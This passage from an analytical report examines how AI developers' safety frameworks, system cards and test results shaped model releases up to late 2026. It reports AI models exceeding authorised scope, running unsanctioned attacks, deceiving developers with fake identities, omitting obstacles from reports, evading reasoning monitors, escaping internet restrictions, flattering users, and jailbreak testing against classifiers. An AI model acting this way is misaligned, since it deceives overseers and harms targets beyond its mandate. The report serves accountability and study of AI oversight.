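OpenAI separately commits to publishing, for major deployments, the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each area, its reasoning for the deployment decision and any other context that was decisive. It promises to disclose more about the decision than Anthropic does for its cards, although OpenAI may summarise or redact material to protect its intellectual property or safety.

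OpenAI has been revising the framework, which dates from April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company said it needed an approach that went beyond the current version. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the framework was being rewritten. OpenAI was still using the framework's levels on 5 November, when it rated a specialised hacking model "Critical", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

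The timing matters because the 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for its top level, Critical. OpenAI committed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, still linked to the 2025 framework and set out the safeguards itself. OpenAI could argue that this met the condition, but it was writing the standard for a model it had already built and wanted to release.

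In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The advisory group relies on the reports it receives for its information, so the staffing of the teams that prepare them affects the procedure even if the rules stay the same.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses *critical capability levels*, points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. In the September 2025 version, these levels covered misuse (including weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), the acceleration of AI research, and, more tentatively, models that might undermine human control. Google sets the alert threshold for its "early warning" tests below the critical level, to leave time to prepare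 before a later model reaches it.

Once a model reaches a critical level that calls for protection against misuse, Google staff prepare a *safety case*, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. A corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release. As at OpenAI, the steps follow a fixed order, but the body has to use its judgement to decide whether the case is adequate. Google also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

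In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta first specified catastrophic outcomes, such as a major cyberattack, and then asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause one. If it would, and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop development. If the model would help significantly but not enable the whole scenario, Meta would hold back the release until it had reduced the risk. OpenAI credits the framework as a partial source for its own criteria for which dangers to track.

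xAI took a different route in its risk management framework of August 2025 and published numbers. It would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as those about biological weapons, and lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they believe when under pressure. Outsiders can check rules like these easily. They can still be lenient, since a model that lied on 49% of the questions would pass.

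### Which steps are decision rules?

Most of the provisions above specify what happens once a model crosses a threshold, but they leave the developer to judge whether it has. The table lists the main provisions at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Provision | Consequence fixed in advance | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity | Safeguards before external deployment, plus security controls | Whether the model is High, and whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
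| OpenAI: High in AI self-improvement | Security controls only | Whether the model is High |
| OpenAI: Critical in any area | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Whether the model is Critical, and which safeguards are adequate |
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as the present ones | Whether replacement measures are as strong |
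| Anthropic: highly capable model, clear lead | Delay until there is a strong argument for safety | Whether there is a lead, and whether the argument is strong |
| Anthropic: highly capable model, careful competitors | Delay until precautions match theirs | How good the competitors' precautions are |
| Anthropic: overall risk assessment | None | The level of risk, and whether benefits justify it |

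OpenAI's indicative thresholds come closest to showing which test results would change a release decision, because they are numbers set in advance. But a score above a threshold only suggests that a model may have reached a given capability level, and OpenAI's advisory group also weighs other evidence, including the test's reliability. This is sensible when a test is a rough substitute for real danger, but it means that a reader who sees a score just below a threshold cannot infer what OpenAI would have done if the score had been just above it.

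Anthropic generally doesn't offer such numbers, and says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Part of the difficulty, according to the Mythos Preview card, is that the model scored near the maximum on many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company had to rely more on trends and on the impressions of staff who had used the model.

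The frameworks also differ in the subjects they cover. OpenAI has thresholds for cybersecurity and Anthropic's policy has none, so the same alarming result in a hacking test can oblige OpenAI to act but leave the decision to Anthropic. Anthropic's policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview, but it chose to. A developer can therefore be stricter than its rules, and readers can't tell from the framework alone when it is.

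At both companies, a release could depend on a competitor's conduct as well as on the model's own test results. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it, and it must remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's equivalent is the marginal-risk argument, and the decision then goes to the board and the trust.

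### What the cards leave out

To understand why a developer released a model, a reader would also want to know at least who disagreed, what else the company considered, how commercial pressure affected the schedule, and when the company decided. The Mythos Preview card is a demanding test of whether cards provide this information, because it devotes a section to Anthropic's decision and that decision was unusual.

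That section clearly explains that the restriction was due to the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, but it doesn't identify who made the decision. The officer's role, described a few pages later, concerns the risk assessment under the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the restriction fell outside that policy. The restriction, which is the most important outcome in the card, therefore didn't come from the procedure the card documents best.

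Neither of the card's accounts of process includes any disagreement. Anthropic asks colleagues to criticize the risk assessment, but the card does not report what they objected to. For risk reports, this feedback goes to the chief executive, the officer, the board and the trust, but there is no requirement to publish it. OpenAI records the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, but the company does not promise to tell the public if its leadership overrules the group. Confidentiality may help staff speak more freely, but a card could report an objection without naming the person who made it.

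The card covers alternatives somewhat better. Anthropic concludes that the risk from novel biological weapons would have stayed low even if it had released the model generally. Anthropic restricted the model because of the risk of cyberattacks, but the card doesn't explain why the company chose to give access to a small group of partners rather than release the model more widely with stronger filters, or wait.

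That account also doesn't mention rivals' launches, expected revenue or a target date. Anthropic's policy requires it to analyse its competitors only in a risk report, and only if it considers the industry's absolute risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. OpenAI has disclosed more about the burden of its precautions. In an August blog post, it wrote that new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. These disclosures don't show how much delay the company was willing to accept.

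Dates are the easiest of the four to supply. The Mythos Preview card dates the first internal use to 24 February and its own publication to 7 April, 42 days later. Neither account of process dates the officer's determination or the decision to limit access. The missing dates matter because Anthropic also discloses that, late in its evaluations, it discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities. A reader cannot tell whether Anthropic made the decision before or after finding them. OpenAI has dated two of its assessments of Astra's capabilities, to 7 August and 1 September, but a reader would also need to know when its leadership approved the release.

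## When have test results changed a release, and when have they not?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used before, and released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without them. The difference followed from test results under a rule Anthropic had already written. Most later cases lack at least one of these parts, whether the test result, the existing rule or the resulting change to the release. To compare cases, it helps to ask what the developer found, what it did, whether a decision rule required that action, whether the system card explains it, and what else could account for it.

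### Claude Opus 4: a rule applied

Under Anthropic's scaling policy at the time, Opus 4 could stay at AI Safety Level 2 only if the company could rule out the need for Level 3. The relevant threshold was giving people with a basic technical background significant help with weapons of mass destruction. In an uplift trial on acquiring biological weapons, participants using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it did not conclude that it had, so the policy required Level 3. It judged that Sonnet 4 could stay at Level 2.

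For Opus 4, Anthropic tightened security around the model's weights and added *classifiers*, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers, to block a narrow range of questions about such weapons. Readers of the card could follow how the test results led to these measures.

Sonnet 4 did not get the extra protection, although the same company released both models on the same day and covered them in one card. The models' assessed danger can explain this difference, but the prospect of publication and the length of the card cannot, because they were the same for both models.

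The rule did not prevent the launch, however, because Anthropic had been preparing the Level 3 protections for some time and could switch them on without delaying the release. Eight days before the release, it also amended the policy so that the Level 3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as staff with standing access to the systems that handle the model's weights. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic could have met the earlier requirement. The case is good evidence that a rule can determine a model's safeguards, but weak evidence that it would have stopped a release if the safeguards had not been ready.

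### Claude Mythos Preview: a restriction without a rule

Eleven months later, Anthropic made a much bigger change to a release, one that its policy did not require. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only to partner organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limit its use to cybersecurity, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws.

The details of the restriction fit the alarming result, which was in cybersecurity. The partners were best placed to fix the software flaws before attackers could use them. Most of the other assessments were fairly reassuring. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far on nearly every measure and judged the biological risk to be low. If Anthropic had only wanted a quiet trial with a few customers, it would have had no reason to choose partners for their role in software security or to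 forbid other uses.

A shortage of computing power may still have contributed. Mythos Preview was more than twice the price of the models that followed it. When Anthropic launched the next model in June, it openly rationed subscribers' access. It included the model in their plans for two weeks and promised a longer period "if capacity allows". The company could have faced a similar limit in April. A shortage would mean Anthropic gave up less by restricting the release, though it would not explain the choice of partners.

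No rule applied, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how strong a hacking result had to be to produce this outcome. Anthropic would have to make the same judgement about its next model, because it had said in April that it hoped to offer models this capable to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model in two forms

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a model with somewhat stronger hacking skills. It gave Mythos 5 to its existing cybersecurity partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anyone could use Fable 5, which has the same weights with additional classifiers. When a classifier detects a request about a restricted subject, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic estimated that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

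Tests of the safeguards mattered most for this decision. With the classifiers set to block requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking evaluations, but these runs did not include attempts to get around the classifiers. To test whether people could get around them, Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. More than 1,000 hours of attempts produced none. One outside partner also tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests, and none got the model to comply.

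The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial period of testing. Anthropic released the model anyway. It argued that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that the aim is to make them slow and difficult enough for the company to catch them before anyone uses them at scale. This is a reasonable standard for a safeguard, but Anthropic had not said beforehand how much progress by an outside tester would be too much.

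In biology, a test result was more directly linked to a restriction. Anthropic's classifiers had previously blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Mythos 5 then beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a viral shell, a skill useful in gene therapy and potentially in designing dangerous viruses. Anthropic cited this result as a reason it was no longer certain that narrow blocking was enough, and it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons, so this restriction too went further than the threshold required.

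The June card describes the two versions and gives considerable detail on how well the safeguards held up. But it omits the central argument for the form of the release, which is the reasoning behind the cyber, biology and chemistry classifiers. For that, Anthropic refers readers to its launch announcement, published the same day.

Anthropic also wrote in the announcement that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". With more time, it might have built filters that interfered less with harmless work. Some of the new classifiers also protect Anthropic's business. They detect attempts to train competing models on Claude's answers and, in the version described in the card, requests for help in building frontier language models. Anthropic gives safety reasons for both, including that copied capabilities could reappear in models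 with weaker safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the decision was due to safety and how much to commercial interest.

### GPT-6 Astra: restricted hacking and disputed alignment

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September was similar, except that the company's own framework required safeguards. It required them because OpenAI had rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, but it did not specify which ones.

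OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users and software developers. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the strongest cyber functions remained limited to a small group of trusted testers. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that everyone else got help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, while OpenAI blocked advanced work such as writing exploits. Astra was good at the blocked work, scoring 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of exploiting software flaws.

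For Astra's release, OpenAI also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside customers let the model use tools, which it said took significant computing power. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own coding work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test results alone don't obviously explain the added monitoring. The better explanation is probably that in July, agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the break-in drew public attention.

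OpenAI also built a test from the incident to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards and that Astra never did. The company called Astra its most aligned model.

AISI tested Astra before its planned public release, which OpenAI then scrapped. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, while GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set, never did. In some runs, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers or continued an attack after a written instruction that its targets were out of bounds. Sometimes it reasoned that an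 action was out of scope and then took it.

OpenAI's test suggested a large improvement in how well Astra stays within its limits, a question central to the release, while the test by AISI, a government body, suggested a decline. The results do not flatly contradict each other, because the two tests used different tasks and AISI ran its own without OpenAI's standard safeguards. AISI also warned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation, and a more capable model will complete more attacks if it is equally willing to try them. The OpenAI card has a section on AISI's alignment evaluations, so the company did not rely only on its own tests, but no published rule determined which kind of result would count for more.

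The cyber restriction also led to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised security research that OpenAI released in November. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, Riley describes it as trained to attack only targets the researcher has permission to attack. A company can have good safety reasons to reserve a capability for vetted customers and also gain a separate product from doing so.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a launch cancelled

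OpenAI planned to release its next flagship model in October, in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Of the cases here, this is the clearest sign that test results changed a planned release.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* why the company had paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The newspaper's report did not identify them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The model sometimes went beyond its authorized task without asking. It was also more deceptive, in that it did not always report accurately what it had and had not done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*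 adds that it used external tools when this was unsafe.

These faults came with an improvement. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than earlier models to giving up when a task became hard, which OpenAI calls laziness. A more persistent model may be more likely to find an unauthorised way round an obstacle, so the company had to weigh persistence against obedience. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said, as quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

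No published threshold appears to have required the decision. OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, while the problems here were in how the model behaved. Jain spoke of a "bar" that the model didn't quite meet, but OpenAI has not published what the bar was or whether anyone had set it before seeing the results.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a card for the model either. Its online collection of system cards covers deployed systems, so a cancelled model falls outside it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers a different model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra. Anthropic did better in this respect with Mythos Preview, because it published a full card for a model that most people could not use.

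GPT-6.1 Astra helps separate the effect of testing from the effect of publishing, because its test results seem to have changed the decision, although they never appeared in a card. The prospect of publication could still have had some influence. If OpenAI had released the model, it would have had to publish a card saying that its new flagship was more deceptive than the old one, or leave out a finding its staff knew about.

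Outside pressure is the main rival explanation for OpenAI's reported cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to bar OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists other break-ins that had come to light, including one at Australia's public health insurance system. Days earlier, OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that this incident involved a model other than Astra.

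A flagship that went beyond its instructions would have been unusually embarrassing in those weeks, and OpenAI might have tolerated the same scores in a calmer month. But the company went ahead with GPT-6.1 Terra, which suggests that something about the flagship itself also mattered. It was also a bad time commercially to cancel a release, because OpenAI's annual developer conference began the next day and Anthropic had just released Claude Sonnet 5.5.

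### What OpenAI released instead

The cancellation delayed OpenAI by about seven weeks. The company kept the underlying base model for later versions, planned further training that rewarded the right behaviour, and began investigating what caused the faults. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception". According to the card's summary, which thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the systems that monitor its written reasoning.

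One of the two faults Jain had named, poor reporting to the user, was still worse in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra when GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. This does not prove that OpenAI lowered its standard, because GPT-6.2 Astra may omit obstacles much less often than the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra did, or stay within its permissions much more reliably. OpenAI also says that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training and has introduced safety cases. But without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI held GPT-6.2 Astra to the same standard or a lower one. A short card with GPT-6.1 Astra's results on just the two evaluations it failed would have made the comparison possible.

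OpenAI changed the GPT-6.2 release in response to other results. In a test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI adjusted the models' refusals after the jailbreak tests and also tightened the default limits on risky cyber requests. It acknowledged that the tighter limits made the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. It said it was investigating why the obstacles were omitted.

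Competition could have influenced the timing, and could help to explain why OpenAI released a model with a known reporting fault. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The company may also have considered the fault minor, but OpenAI has given no figure for how much omission it would accept, so readers cannot tell from the card whether it did.

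### GPT-4o: testers had doubts

OpenAI has described one earlier release as a mistake. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them, agreed with them too readily and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI wrote in its account of the episode, published on 2 May, that its automated evaluations had looked good and that users in a trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and so had no measurements to support their impression. The company considered holding the update back but launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

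OpenAI had no rule for what to do when scores were good but testers had doubts. GPT-4o's system card could not have explained the choice either, because it was published in August 2024, before the decision was made. The best defence of the release is that testers often have vague doubts before a launch, and a company that stopped for all of them would release very little. But OpenAI had also begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers, so approval from trial users was weak evidence about the behaviour that made the testers uneasy.

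Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when the evidence was qualitative. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise, although OpenAI had evaluation scores to act on in 2026 and only impressions in 2025.

### Testing under time pressure

Tests can also have less effect on a release if the developer leaves too little time for them. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing for the original GPT-4o launch into about a week, and that staff had been invited to a launch party before testing was complete. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It published the system card in August, about three months after releasing the model.

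In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers now had only days to assess new models, compared with months for earlier ones. Some former employees also objected that OpenAI ran tests on earlier versions of its models rather than the versions it released. OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient, that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks, and that the tested versions were essentially the same as the released ones.

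OpenAI's point about automation is fair, because a few days of automated tests could cover far more questions in 2025 than in 2023. The point applies less well to work that needs people. Participants in an uplift trial need time to complete their tasks, and an outside expert who finds something odd on the fourth day has little time to investigate it before the end of the week.

Neither report identified a dangerous result that OpenAI ignored. Both relied heavily on unnamed people, some of whom had left the company, so they are better evidence about incentives than about any single release decision. If staff have already received invitations to the launch party, a worrying test result has to be serious enough to justify cancelling it. A fixed testing period with no launch date would leave the decision open.

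### Fable 5: a repair outside the model

In a less prominent case, the Fable 5 card reports "some regressions" in how the model responded to users talking about suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement in some areas of child safety. Anthropic released the model and reported that it had largely dealt with these issues by changing the *system prompt* on claude.ai, the instructions its chat service gives the model before each conversation. It planned to address them through training in later models.

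Here testing changed the product but did not delay it. The fix is in claude.ai's system prompt, so it does not apply when another company builds Fable 5 into its own app. For example, a business running a companion chatbot would start with the model's trained behaviour and have to write suitable instructions itself. How much this matters depends on how far the model had regressed and how well the new instructions worked in testing.

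Anthropic's scaling policy deals with catastrophic risks, so none of its thresholds applied. Changing a prompt takes much less time than retraining a model, and Anthropic may have judged the result good enough for the service where most vulnerable users would encounter the model. The company also says it was eager to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could. The card discloses the regression and the repair, but the summary doesn't discuss whether the company considered waiting.

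### Is publicised caution a form of marketing?

An old objection to cases like these is that a company advertises its product by calling it dangerous. Saying that a model is too powerful for the public can impress investors and customers who have no way to try it. When OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, citing possible misuse, critics dismissed the announcement as publicity. OpenAI released the full model nine months later.

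The restricted releases of 2026 give this objection some support. Anthropic announced the restrictions on Mythos 5 in its launch post for Fable 5, and in the same paragraph described Mythos 5's cybersecurity capabilities as the strongest of any model in the world. OpenAI advertised Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench in its launch announcement, although the public version would not write exploits. Both companies now sell or plan to sell wider access to vetted customers, who may value it more because others can't have it.

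A restriction can work even if it is also good publicity. If a stranger cannot use Fable 5 to attack a hospital's network, the hospital benefits whether or not Anthropic also gets good publicity. The restrictions also have drawbacks. Fable 5 redirects harmless biology questions to a weaker model, GPT-6.2 does worse than its predecessor at legitimate security work, and OpenAI uses computing power to monitor its customers' agents. A company that only wanted publicity could have made the same claims with much narrower filters.

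Outsiders can also check some of the claims. AISI tested both companies' models. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra discovered and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, but that no model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges, which involved fully protected targets.

The marketing explanation fits GPT-6.1 Astra worst. Customers may be drawn to a model that can break into any browser, but probably not to one that misreports its own work. OpenAI may have gained some credit for restraint when it badly needed it, but it gave up a flagship launch on the eve of its conference. For Mythos Preview, by contrast, a developer concerned about safety would have made much the same announcement as one seeking publicity, and nothing published so far distinguishes the two motives.

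### Cases that outsiders never see

All of these cases became public because somebody chose to disclose them or because something went wrong. When a developer drops a model before announcing it, or retrains it after a bad result, outsiders normally don't find out, so any count of known cases will understate the influence of testing. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra almost went unnoticed too. The model has no card, and outsiders know about its faults mainly from one newspaper interview.

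When a developer overrides a warning and nothing goes wrong, outsiders are just as unlikely to hear about it. OpenAI described its testers' doubts about a GPT-4o update after users had noticed that the model was too flattering. If the flattery had been milder, users might not have complained, and OpenAI might not have withdrawn the update or published an account of it. Cases where a bad result changed a release and cases where it didn't can both go unreported, so we can't tell from the known cases how often a bad result changes a release.

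In these cases, test results have led developers to add safeguards, to split one model into public and restricted versions, and to cancel a launch. So far, they have not led any developer to give up a level of capability for long. Anthropic offered the public a filtered Mythos-class model nine weeks after withholding the first one, and OpenAI replaced its cancelled flagship in seven weeks.

The table sets out the cases in the order of their release decisions. "Rule" means a published decision rule that required the outcome.

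| Case | Finding | Decision | Rule? | Explanation in the card | Other possible influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | No ignored danger reported; about a week of safety testing | Launch on schedule | No | Card came three months later | Fixed launch date |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers felt behaviour was slightly off | Launch, then withdrawal | No | None; separate account afterwards | Good scores and user approval |
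| OpenAI models, report of April 2025 | No ignored danger reported; days for some tests | Launches continued | No | Not applicable to a single card | Competition; faster automated tests |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out the weapons threshold | Release with Level 3 protections | Yes | Yes | Protections were ready; security standard narrowed beforehand |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Finds and exploits unknown software flaws | Access for selected partners only | No | Reason given; alternatives missing | Computing capacity; publicity |
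| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Strong hacking and biology skills; safeguards mostly held | Filtered public version, restricted version | Partly; new filters went further | Partly; main reasoning in launch post | Speed; protection from competitors |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Worse responses on suicide and self-harm | Release with a changed system prompt | No | Fault and repair disclosed | Speed; retraining takes longer |
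| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity; mixed evidence on staying in scope | Staged release, strongest cyber functions restricted | Safeguards yes, their form no | Partly; more in separate posts | July break-in; separate product for security work |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deceptive; exceeded its permissions | Planned launch cancelled | None published | No card apparent | Senate hearing, lawsuit, earlier incidents |
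| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Omits obstacles more often; easier to jailbreak; stronger at hacking | Release with tighter cyber limits and adjusted refusals | Safeguards yes; none published for omissions | Faults disclosed; acceptable level not stated | Competition; fundraising |

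## Does the published evidence support the safety conclusions?

To check a safety conclusion in a system card, a reader has to follow five steps. The developer runs a test, obtains a result, compares it with a threshold or with human experts' scores, infers what the model could do in the real world, and draws a conclusion about safety. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of a set of questions about failed laboratory experiments. That score is hard to interpret without knowing that experts score 40%. Even a model that beats experts at answering questions may not be much help to someone working in a laboratory. The developer still has to explain what it infers about real harm from the 60% score, and which score would have led it to a different conclusion.

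System cards usually report the test and the result. They give much weaker support for inferences from that result to real harm, and they sometimes also leave out the comparison.

### The criticism in 2025

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He complained that the companies published results, often strong ones, without explaining why those results indicated safety.

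OpenAI reported four biology tests of knowledge and troubleshooting for its o3 model. It described the first as nearing *saturation*, the point at which models score too high for a test to tell them apart. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Stein-Perlman thought the scores, if anything, suggested that o3 was already dangerous, and OpenAI had not explained why it thought otherwise.

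Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests but did not compare them with human performance. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 4 to be below its biological threshold and repeatedly noted that it was less capable than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, and a model weaker than a dangerous one can still be dangerous. So the decision to give Opus 4 stronger safeguards was easier for readers of Anthropic's system card to follow than the decision not to give them to Sonnet 4.

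The hacking results had similar gaps. OpenAI's Deep Research system solved 70% of a set of professional-level challenges without using the internet. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at such challenges, but it did not define sufficient success. Anthropic named two kinds of network challenge as key indicators of catastrophic risk. Opus 4 solved two of the four challenges of the first kind, while an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had solved none. For the second kind, Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 did generally better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of three. Google's hacking scores were low enough to fit its reassuring conclusion, but Google also gave no threshold.

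AI Lab Watch also criticised weak elicitation, which makes a model look less capable than it is. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks when Anthropic tested it, but it had scored 0.51 when tested by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

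Stein-Perlman said he had picked these examples because they were bad, since public information did not allow a systematic analysis. They show that elicitation can change a result enormously, but not how often it does. Anthropic had also warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Meta was right that its model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, and Stein-Perlman agreed, but Meta's tests had not established this.

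### A standard for reporting tests

To measure how common such gaps were, researchers needed an agreed list of what a card should contain. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed one for chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. One precedent they used was the reporting guidelines for clinical trials.

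STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. The first five groups cover the threat a test concerns, how the test was built and graded, how the testers elicited the model's best performance, how the model scored, and how people scored on the same questions. Under the sixth, on interpretation, a developer should connect its conclusion to the evidence, state what results would have disproved it, and disclose whether it specified them in advance. The developer should also predict how models will perform in the near future, report how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment, and describe any notable disagreement about them. The last two items concern the release decision as much as the test.

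McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to leave out details that could help an attacker, as long as an independent body sees them and vouches for them publicly. They also stress that STREAM assesses the reporting and not the tests, so a developer could get full marks for a thorough description of a poor test.

Two months later, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the cards for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they chose because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the researchers independently judged whether the developer's account satisfied, partially satisfied or did not satisfy each criterion. All three then discussed the marks and invited the companies to object before finalising them. All three had helped to write STREAM, so this was not an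 independent trial of the standard.

No card reported all its tests well. OpenAI at least partially met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one of its tests and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19. When Reed and colleagues combined the best reporting from the three cards, it at least partially met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met 8. Each company could therefore have improved its card considerably by adopting the others' best reporting practices.

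None of the cards met the remaining seven. The most notable omissions were sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have overturned the developer's conclusion. The systematic scoring supports Stein-Perlman's earlier, repeated complaints about the last omission.

Reed and colleagues also compared Google's six results with published expert scores, which Google had left out. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is rough because one of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test, but it makes the results look much less reassuring than Google's own comparison with earlier Gemini models.

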